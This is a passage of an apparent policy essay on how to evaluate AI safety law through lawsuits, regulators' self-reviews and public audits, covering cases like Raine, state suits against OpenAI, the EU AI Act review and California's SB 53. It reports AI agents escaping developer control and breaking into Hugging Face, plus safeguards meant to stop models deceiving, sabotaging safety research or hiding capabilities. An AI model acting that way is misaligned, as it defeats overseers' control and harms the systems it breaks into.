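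The litigation has moved slowly. In February 2026, a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others for joint management, over the parents' objection, then paused all twelve and barred discovery motions until another judge took charge (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026)). In July, lawyers predicted that roughly two dozen suits would grow to 50 or more and that the litigation could last years (Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026)). A year after the Raines sued, the new judge was still appointing lead lawyers for the claimants (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

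Neither case can show whether California's newer chatbot law, SB 243, works, because both boys died before it took effect in January 2026. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets injured people sue over violations. But internal documents from *Raine* could reveal what one large company did when no such rule applied, and an assessor of SB 243 would need that kind of baseline.

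### What gets lost before a verdict

Only about 1% of civil cases in US federal courts reach trial. A settlement can suit both a grieving family and a company that fears a large award, but it leaves everyone else without a finding on whether the company took reasonable care. Settlements also skew the verdicts that courts do reach, because a company has good reason to settle the cases with the most damaging documents and fight the ones it expects to win.

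Documents can stay secret even while a case continues, because judges often let companies mark them confidential. Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest groups of federal product-defect cases over two decades. Claimants can sometimes insist that documents be made public. When Minnesota settled with the tobacco industry in 1998, the companies had to keep millions of pages of internal documents public, and researchers still use them.

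In arbitration, a private decision-maker resolves a dispute, usually without a public record. OpenAI's terms of use require it for most disputes unless a user opts out in time. A Texas mother told a Senate hearing in 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration because of terms her son accepted at 15. But in an antitrust case about cloud computing, a federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). Arbitration clauses also don't bind states or people who never accepted the terms, such as someone whose data a model takes without permission.

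Delay is especially harmful in AI cases because a company may withdraw a model before a court rules on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a 2028 verdict in *Raine* would concern the testing of a model that ordinary users lost two years earlier.

A company can also win before anyone examines its safeguards. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the judge agrees, the case will end without the court hearing evidence on whether ChatGPT's safeguards were adequate.

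Courts can move quickly when the request is small. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Within about a week, a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order may have protected her, but it applied only to his account.

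### The states' suits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. He alleges that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, failed to warn people of its dangers, and created a public nuisance by releasing it without proper safeguards (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

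Two weeks later, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI has paused training of its most capable models, but the motion is unlikely to be the cause, because Walker and Lotz's report shows that OpenAI had announced the pause by the day of the motion.

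A hearing on the injunction could bring out evidence long before a trial, because the judge has to consider whether Florida is likely to win. But the state mainly accuses OpenAI of deception and carelessness. Proving this would show that OpenAI broke Florida law, and perhaps that voluntary safeguards weren't enough, but not whether California's framework duty or any other AI safety rule reduces risk. If the court ordered independent guardrails, someone would also have to assess whether that new rule works.

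On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse it of hurting children and deceiving adults, for instance through dangerous medical advice and responses that encourage paranoia (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI says that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that it will keep improving them. The suits are at an early stage.

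Eight verdicts would provide much less evidence about ChatGPT's safeguards than eight independent tests would. The states share the same outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If Iowa won and Idaho lost, it would probably be because of a difference in the law or the judge, since people in both states use the same ChatGPT.

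Some of the states also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). This would put the burden of proof on the company. Because there is currently no accepted test of alignment, a judge who granted the request would in effect be banning such models.

These suits could easily end in a settlement, as the states' case against Meta did. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial and settled claims by nearly every state. Levy notes that the measures didn't bind the rest of the industry, though Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A deal like this can change a product faster than legislation can, but it doesn't establish which features did the harm, as a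 verdict could. In a settlement with OpenAI, the states could ask for regular data on outcomes as well as new safeguards, so that outsiders could check whether the safeguards helped.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. No court had ruled by the following day, when Bot Mutiny described the complaint.

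The groups may be able to meet the first requirement, which is standing to sue. They claim that the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024, in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's highest court let an organisation sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law after the organisation had spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission.

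Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Two are recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. A court can determine whether a model broke into a computer and whether this violated existing law, but a trial is a poor way to predict whether superintelligence is too dangerous to build.

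California judges can also decline to hear an Unfair Competition Law claim that would require them to do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to hear a claim that nursing homes were understaffed, because the state health department was better placed to determine how much staff each home needed. The AI companies will probably make a similar argument, though the nonprofits can reply that no California agency has the power to halt AI development.

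Even a complete victory for the nonprofits wouldn't show how well current AI rules work. The judge would be deciding whether the companies had broken the law, and an order to stop would replace the current rules without testing them. The nonprofits are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division for going too fast. According to Bot Mutiny, another lawsuit accuses the same four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

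### How few injuries become lawsuits

Nobody can work out from two dozen lawsuits how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Medicine has the best evidence on how poorly lawsuits represent injuries as a whole, because researchers can look for injuries in hospital records whether or not the patient sued.

The Harvard Medical Practice Study randomly sampled about 31,000 patient records from 51 New York hospitals in 1984. Trained staff picked out suspicious cases, and doctors then judged whether treatment had injured the patient and whether negligence was to blame. The study estimated that treatment caused injuries in 3.7% of hospital stays and that negligence caused just over a quarter of those injuries, or about 27,000 across the state in a year.

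In 1991, Russell Localio and colleagues matched these records to the state's files on malpractice claims. Of 280 patients with negligent injuries, only 8 had sued, or about 1.5% after weighting the sample to represent the whole state. Because the estimate depends on eight people, it is imprecise, but the plausible range only goes up to about 3%. Most of the claims they found came from patients in whom the doctors had seen no negligent injury. An assessor who relied on lawsuits would have missed nearly all the negligence and spent most of the time on cases without any.

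David Studdert and colleagues (2006) started from the claims instead. Doctors reviewed 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five insurers and judged that 37% involved no medical error. Patients received money in 73% of the cases where an error had injured them, and in 28% of those where they had an injury but there was no error. So once a claim is filed, the system separates good claims from bad ones fairly well, but it is slow and expensive. The average claim took five years from injury to resolution, and lawyers' fees, experts' fees and other administrative costs came to 54 cents for every dollar that patients received.

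An earlier, less encouraging follow-up of the New York claims found that payment depended on how disabled the patient was, not on whether the doctors had found negligence. But it covered only 46 closed claims, so Studdert's results deserve more weight.

AI lawsuits probably have a similar bias, though towards different injuries. A patient may never learn that a surgeon made a mistake, whereas Adam Raine's parents could read his conversations with ChatGPT. If a model copies a business's files, the business may have no such record. Lawsuits will therefore tend to overrepresent chatbot deaths and underrepresent intrusions that victims don't notice. Even for chatbots, lawsuits are a poor guide to the total number of injuries. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people each week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.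 Many of them were surely in distress already, and we can't tell from the lawsuits how many ChatGPT helped or harmed.

### When liability is better than regulation

In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained that the threat of paying damages works better than rules set in advance if companies know more about the risks than regulators do and can pay for the harm they might cause, if their victims would probably sue, and if lawsuits cost less to administer than regulation.

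Frontier developers know more about their own models than regulators do, which favours liability. Their advantage isn't overwhelming, because they don't know how likely a catastrophe is either, and competition may tempt them to underestimate it.

AI companies' inability to pay for the largest harms is a much bigger problem. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm, so society should want it. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion. For that company, the precaution saves only $500 million in expected damages, half of what it costs, so a company that cared only about money would skip it.

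Victims of a catastrophe might also be unable to sue. They might struggle to prove which model helped a terrorist, and a catastrophe could destroy the courts or kill the claimants. Liability's one remaining advantage is its lower administrative cost, because a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones, while courts spend nothing until somebody is hurt. But that saving is small compared with the harm at stake, so Shavell's conditions strongly favour regulating catastrophic AI risk.

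Shavell recommended using liability and regulation together. He warned that if complying with a rule protected companies from all lawsuits, they would have no reason to do more than the rule required. Such protection would also remove one of the few ways to discover that a rule is too weak, since no court would examine an accident at a company that had obeyed it.

### Punitive damages for near-disasters

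A company can't pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge it for the risk earlier, when a similar failure causes a smaller accident. "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024) proposes doing this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

Suppose a weakness in a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance that releasing it will cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million. The same weakness also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident costing $10 million. If the company must pay $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the minor accident happens, its expected payment is $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. The company then has a financial reason to fix the weakness before release.

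Weil's scheme would bring courts unusually close to assessing risk, because a jury would have to estimate how much catastrophic risk remained after the company's precautions. But the award depends heavily on that estimate. Punitive damages would be $100 million if the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million, and $10 billion if it put the chance at 1 in 10,000. Experts' estimates differ by more than this factor of 100, and each side would choose its own experts.

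US law is another obstacle. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so Weil would need courts or legislatures to drop that requirement. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), which is separate from the State Farm seat-belt case, that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In the example above, that would limit them to less than $100 million instead of $1 billion. A 1993 case, *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, gives Weil a partial answer, because several justices compared an award with the harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused. It is unclear whether judges would extend that reasoning to the end of civilisation.

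Small accidents and near misses may have different causes from catastrophes. If so, damages awarded for small accidents would encourage companies to take the wrong precautions. If the first serious failure is a catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to award damages for the risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the sort of accident Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but suggested that something much worse could happen. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under his scheme, jurors would hear evidence about how an escape like that could end in disaster and then put a dollar value on the risk. OpenAI would probably settle before they could. It would still have an incentive to be careful, because the settlement would reflect the award it feared, but no jury would have estimated the risk.

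## Regulators reviewing their own rules

A regulator can demand documents from every company it supervises, including those that have never had an accident, and ask again a year later, without waiting for somebody to be hurt and sue. Outside an AI company, the regulator is probably the most likely to know whether a safety rule has changed what the company does. But its officials may have written the rule themselves, and if they conclude that it has failed, they will have to explain why.

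### What a regulator can find out

The EU's AI Office has extensive powers over the AI systems it supervises. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works, and preserve documents. If the company ignores a formal demand for information, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Office can also appoint outside experts. The regulation's preamble calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the preamble isn't binding.

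California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Outsiders usually can't test those models. Officials who kept the summaries could check after an incident whether the developer had foreseen it, and whether its forecasts were improving.

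California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has used his power to ask questions to obtain a figure that no outside researcher could have produced. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

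This figure is still only a count, and an assessor would also need to know how many tests OpenAI ran. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, a state with subpoena powers learned the total but not the details that would show which safeguards had failed.

### The EU's review timetable

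The AI Act requires the European Commission to review the Act at fixed intervals. The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives the full text of the clause. Its main deadlines are:

| Due | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add new areas of high-risk use, extend transparency duties or improve supervision |
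| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office works well and has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | The impact and effectiveness of voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including how enforcement is organised and whether the EU needs a separate agency |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement went in the first years |

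(A further report, on standards for energy-efficient models, has little to do with safety.)

In its reports, due every four years from 2028, the Commission must pay particular attention to national authorities' funding and staff, the fines they have imposed, the technical standards that support the Act, and the number of companies entering the market. These facts help show how institutions perform, but the Commission could collect all of them without learning whether AI had hurt fewer people. Article 112 requires a study of "impact and effectiveness" only for the voluntary codes.

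The 2029 evaluation will probably go further, because under the Commission's guidelines, officials evaluating a law should ask whether it achieved its objectives. Article 112 also requires the Commission to consider effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments. But no clause requires anyone to record a baseline now, and by 2029 it will be too late to collect one.

The review of the AI Office is the clearest case of self-review in the Act. The Office isn't a separate legal body. Marcelin (2026) points out in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, so the Commission will be evaluating part of itself. The Commission must consider whether to upgrade the Office's enforcement powers and increase its resources, and doing both would enlarge its own department.

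The question about a separate agency creates the opposite incentive, because an agency would take work from the Commission. Officials would have a reason to report that the current arrangement was fine if they wanted to keep that work, or that it was struggling if they wanted a bigger budget. Neither answer would depend much on whether the Act reduced risk.

These reviews are subject to some checks. The Commission must take account of findings by the European Parliament, the Council (which represents national governments) and the board of national AI regulators, any of which could carry out its own study. The Commission must also publish the 2029 evaluation, but for the review of the AI Office, Article 112 requires only a report to the Parliament and the Council.

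### Changing the rules before testing them

The 2026 regulation left Article 112 unchanged, but the reviews will have much less evidence because it delayed the Act's duties on high-risk systems. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

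The Commission's first big reports will therefore be due on the day the product duties begin. The 2029 evaluation will cover 20 months of experience with hiring software instead of three years. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. An assessor could compare exempt systems with newer ones that have to comply, which might be the best comparison available under the Act. But companies can launch early to avoid the duties, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

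European Union legislators delayed the high-risk duties when the first scheduled evaluation was still two years away. The duties had never applied, so nobody could have known whether they worked. The evidence for the delay was about implementation problems described in the amendment's preamble. Technical standards and official guidance were late, so companies didn't know exactly how to comply, and national authorities were also not ready on time. Starting on the original date would have cost more than expected.

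National authorities were behind schedule. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate them and name a single point of contact, but in March 2026 Marcelin found contact points for only 8 of the 27 member states on the Commission's list. The list may be out of date, but a country that hasn't named a contact point is unlikely to have inspectors ready.

There was much less evidence about the effects of delay. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). Its call for evidence lasted four weeks. The Commission estimated that the whole package could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, but more than half of that came from relaxing a duty to train staff about AI. The delay accounted for between €68 million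 and €204 million. Niestadt mentions no estimate of the harm the delayed duties might have prevented during the extra 16 months.

Industry groups welcomed the postponement, but telecoms companies wanted more and asked for a full year between the standards being ready and the duties starting. The Commission had proposed starting the duties soon after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with the two new dates as the latest possible. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, wanted fixed dates instead. Legislators agreed, so the duties won't start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

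The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and said the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. Charities and members of the public who answered the call for evidence disputed the need for a new timetable. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed dropping the duties to train staff and to register systems that companies had classed as not high-risk. Legislators kept weaker versions of both duties.

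There was a reasonable case for some delay, because companies can't follow unwritten standards and authorities that don't exist can't check compliance. But the institutions that decided on the delay had helped to cause it. The Commission was responsible for much of the missing guidance, and the national governments that voted for the postponement in the Council had failed to name their authorities on time. An independent reviewer might have reached the same conclusion, but would probably also have asked why the work was late and how the delay would harm the public.

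The Commission also reversed the order set by its own "evaluate first" policy, under which officials study how a law has performed before they propose to change it. According to Niestadt, the amendments were the first step of a simplification programme, and a wider "fitness check" of the EU's digital laws was the second.

The same regulation did strengthen the Act in one respect, by banning AI systems that make fake sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The list of banned practices is one of the lists the Commission must check every year. But Niestadt doesn't include the ban among the main changes in the Commission's proposal, which suggests that the pressure for it came from outside the Commission.

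### California's three reports

SB 53 requires three state bodies to report every year, starting in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must summarise reports from whistleblowers at AI companies. The Department of Technology must report on its yearly review of the law's definitions.

The first two reports will contain only anonymous, combined information. This protects whistleblowers and trade secrets, but readers who can't match incidents to companies can't tell whether a fall in the total reflects better safeguards, less testing or less reporting. SB 53 also exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's public records law, so outside researchers can't use that law to get the originals.

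The Office will at least know how quickly companies report. Companies usually have 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The Office could publish these reporting times without identifying anyone, and they would be a fair measure of compliance.

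None of the three bodies has to report whether developers follow their safety frameworks, whether the frameworks are any good, or whether the law has made a catastrophe less likely. A dispute in the law's second month showed how large this gap is.

### The Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the safety plan it had written for itself. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations. It therefore applied the rating as a precaution.

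Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, and doing that had been illegal in California since January.

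OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

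Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same view, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so hers is one side's account. She adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

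Even on OpenAI's reading, its case depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which nobody could establish. The company admitted that it had no definitive test, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own staff, including an internal safety group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had also assumed that the model had dangerous hacking skills because it couldn't rule them out, yet it concluded that the model lacked autonomy without being able to measure it properly.

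A judge could have settled what the framework meant, and perhaps whether OpenAI had followed it. But only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project couldn't take the dispute to court. Employees can sue under the act only if the company violates their whistleblower rights. When Nolan asked, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

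That is a normal answer from a prosecutor, but it gives an assessor no useful information. The office might have been investigating, accepted OpenAI's reading, or had more urgent work. Each possibility has different implications for whether SB 53 is enforceable, and the law doesn't require the Attorney General ever to reveal which was true.

In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, promising to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings, and that it had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no section on any of the four categories in the models'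 safety reports. OpenAI said again that it was confident it had complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the new models under the older framework, which has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project.

A missing rating should be much easier to prove than a disputed reading of "in conjunction with", because the company's promise was more specific this time and outsiders could check it. But companies can also respond to the law by promising less. Gallagher says Anthropic published a separate compliance document just before SB 53 took effect. She considers it much thinner than the company's voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

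In July, between the two sets of allegations, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models it used internally. This suggests that the disputed safeguard mattered in practice, but it doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right about Codex, a different model that was released to the public.

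A month later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to set tougher security standards and require developers to monitor models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought such rules might be necessary but might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that couldn't afford to comply. A regulator reviewing SB 53 would have to judge OpenAI's proposal using technical evidence that came mostly from OpenAI.

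In August, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring and of obstructing his investigation, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). He also accuses it of deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

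The first page of the complaint over California's largest AI incident so far cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53, its AI safety law. SB 53 may still matter in the case, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. He may have preferred the older laws because they let a judge order a company to change what it does, whereas SB 53 only lets him seek a penalty.

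No court has decided who was right about Codex. California's three yearly reports won't settle the dispute either, because they cover critical safety incidents, whistleblower reports and the law's definition of a frontier model, and the dispute involves none of these. The state could publish all three every year without mentioning the dispute, which is the best early test of whether its law can make a developer keep its commitments.

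### How self-review has gone elsewhere

Other regulators have reviewed their own rules for decades. In January 2011 President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13563 told US agencies to plan reviews of existing rules that might be "outmoded, ineffective, insufficient, or excessively burdensome". In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 22 agencies had planned more than 650 reviews and finished 246 by August 2013. More than 90% of the finished reviews led the agency to revise, clarify or remove part of a rule.

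The agencies had chosen which rules to review, so that figure may not be a sign of unusual honesty. An earlier GAO study, from 2007, covered nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews since 2001. It found that reviews required by law usually changed nothing, while those that agencies chose to do led to changes more often. Agencies tend to choose rules they already want to change, and to find that rules chosen by others are fine.

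Many of the changes after 2011 made rules cheaper to follow. Obama's favourite example was the Environmental Protection Agency's exemption for dairy farmers, who had faced the same precautions against spills as oil companies because milk contains fat. That change was clearly sensible even without accident data. The order also covered rules that were "insufficient", but regulators need evidence of harm to find those, and companies have no reason to complain about a rule that is too weak.

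British law has a similar bias toward lighter regulation. Since 2015, ministers who make regulations affecting business have normally had to review them within five years. They must report how far the regulation achieved its objectives and whether a "less onerous" one could do the same, but they don't have to consider whether a stricter one would do better. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent panel that checks the more expensive cases, has complained repeatedly that departments submit reviews late or not at all.

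Even a review done on time may be unable to separate one rule's effect from another's. Britain's rules on plain cigarette packs took effect on the same day in May 2016 as new EU rules on tobacco products, and smoking was already falling. The health department concluded that the plain-pack rules had met their objectives and recommended keeping them. It had years of sales data and surveys of smokers, far more than anyone has for frontier AI.

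Ellen Mastenbroek and colleagues studied 216 evaluations of EU laws that the European Commission produced between 2000 and 2012, and found patchy coverage and very uneven quality. The Commission has since tightened its procedures. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which includes members recruited from outside the Commission, now checks major evaluations before publication. In 2017 the board gave negative opinions on 7 of the 17 evaluations it examined. This is some evidence that an internal check can be strict, and that many evaluations need one.

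The closest precedent for Article 112 is the review clause in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Commission produced its first report in June 2020, a month late, and its second in July 2024. Both were broadly favourable, and the first concluded that the law had met its objectives. Neither report could compare Europe with and without the GDPR. They were more useful on practical problems, such as understaffed national authorities and slow cooperation on cross-border cases. The EU later adopted new procedures for those cases, so self-review helped improve enforcement there.

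A regulator can also discover that its own rule works much less well than promised. In the 1980s NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, required new cars to have a third brake light, mounted high in the middle. Trials in taxis and company cars had suggested that the light would prevent about half of the crashes in which a braking car is hit from behind. NHTSA then had one of its statisticians, Charles Kahane, repeatedly check the result against police records. In 1998 he and Ellen Hertz reported that the light had cut rear impacts by 8.5% in 1987, but the effect had since settled at 4.3%, probably because drivers had become used to the light.

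Kahane had several advantages that an AI regulator lacks. Rear-end crashes are so common that even a 4% change is easy to detect. He could compare cars built just before the rule with cars built just after it, driving on the same roads in the same year. Police, not manufacturers, collected the records. The finding was also only mildly embarrassing, because the light is so cheap that preventing 4% of rear impacts was still well worth the money.

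### Self-interest against knowledge

People usually worry that regulators will judge their own rules too leniently. An official who has to decide whether her agency's main programme is useless is under pressure to say it isn't, because her budget and her colleagues' jobs are at stake. Similar pressure arises inside AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced the company to slow down. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had given in.

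Regulators can also come under pressure to find against their own rules. In January 2017 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to find two regulations to repeal for every new one they issued. An agency reviewing its rules under that order starts from the conclusion that some must be repealed. The EU's postponement followed a similar political push to cut costs for business. A regulator's view of its own rules may therefore change with the government even if the evidence stays the same.

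Regulators are most candid when everybody already knows that they have failed. In 2007 Northern Rock suffered the first run on a British bank in well over a century. The Financial Services Authority, which supervised the bank, had its internal auditors examine what had gone wrong, and in March 2008 it published their frank finding that its supervision had been unacceptably poor. But a parliamentary committee had blamed the authority two months earlier. With AI, an honest review that came only after a disaster would be too late.

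A regulator's self-interest matters more on some questions than on others. A regulator knows far more than anyone else about whether companies file their reports, which wording confuses them, and how long an investigation takes. It has fairly little reason to hide the answers, and it can often fix the problem itself. On these matters its knowledge easily outweighs its self-interest, so the EU's findings about late standards and missing authorities were probably correct.

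The regulator has less of an advantage than it seems in judging whether its rule reduces harm. It knows no more than an outside researcher with the same files about what companies would have done without the rule. It also has more at stake in this question than in any other about the rule. The case for letting the regulator judge its own rule is therefore weakest on effectiveness, even though nobody can judge effectiveness without the regulator's data.

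Some simple measures would reduce the problem. A regulator could announce in advance what result would count as failure, as Kahane's agency in effect did when it predicted how many crashes the brake light would prevent. It could also assign the evaluation to staff who don't enforce the rule, and let outsiders repeat the analysis. Kahane used police records that other researchers could obtain, whereas California's law keeps incident reports confidential. If the legislature allowed it, the Office of Emergency Services could share the reports with approved researchers who are bound to keep them secret. It could also publish how many companies had reported and how much testing they had done, alongside the number of incidents.

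## Public auditors examining the regulator

Public auditors can read a regulator's files, and their own budgets and reputations don't depend on the rules it enforces. This independence removes the main objection to self-review. But their powers usually cover the regulator and not the companies it supervises, so they may know little about those companies beyond what the regulator has collected.

### How a performance audit works

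Auditors begin by choosing a question and the criteria for answering it. The criteria usually come from the law the agency enforces, the agency's own procedures or recognised good practice. These choices limit what the auditors can find out. For example, if they ask whether an AI regulator inspects every developer once a year, they won't learn whether the inspections make models safer.

Most public auditors have a legal right to see the agency's documents and interview its staff. They seldom read everything, but they might take 50 of 600 case files and redo the work, checking whether officials asked for the right evidence and drew a reasonable conclusion from it. They need a random sample to estimate the error rate across all 600 files, because a hand-picked one shows only that errors occur. They can also test an agency from outside, for instance by phoning it as an ordinary member of the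 public.

Under US government auditing standards, a full finding has four parts: the criterion, what the auditors found, the cause and the effect. Suppose a regulator's manual requires staff to answer incident reports within ten days, and auditors find that 20 of 50 answers took over a month. The cause might be that only two people handle the reports. The effect might be that a dangerous model stayed online for weeks. The effect is also the hardest part to prove, and auditors often say only that harm may have resulted.

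The agency then sees a draft and replies to it. When the New York City Comptroller audited the city's Equal Employment Practices Commission, for example, the published report included the commission's full written response. The auditors generally can't order the agency to do anything, so it can accept or reject each recommendation, and they may return a year or more later to see what it has done. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, says that federal agencies carry out roughly three quarters of its recommendations within four years, but that figure doesn't measure whether the changes worked.

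### What national audit offices have examined

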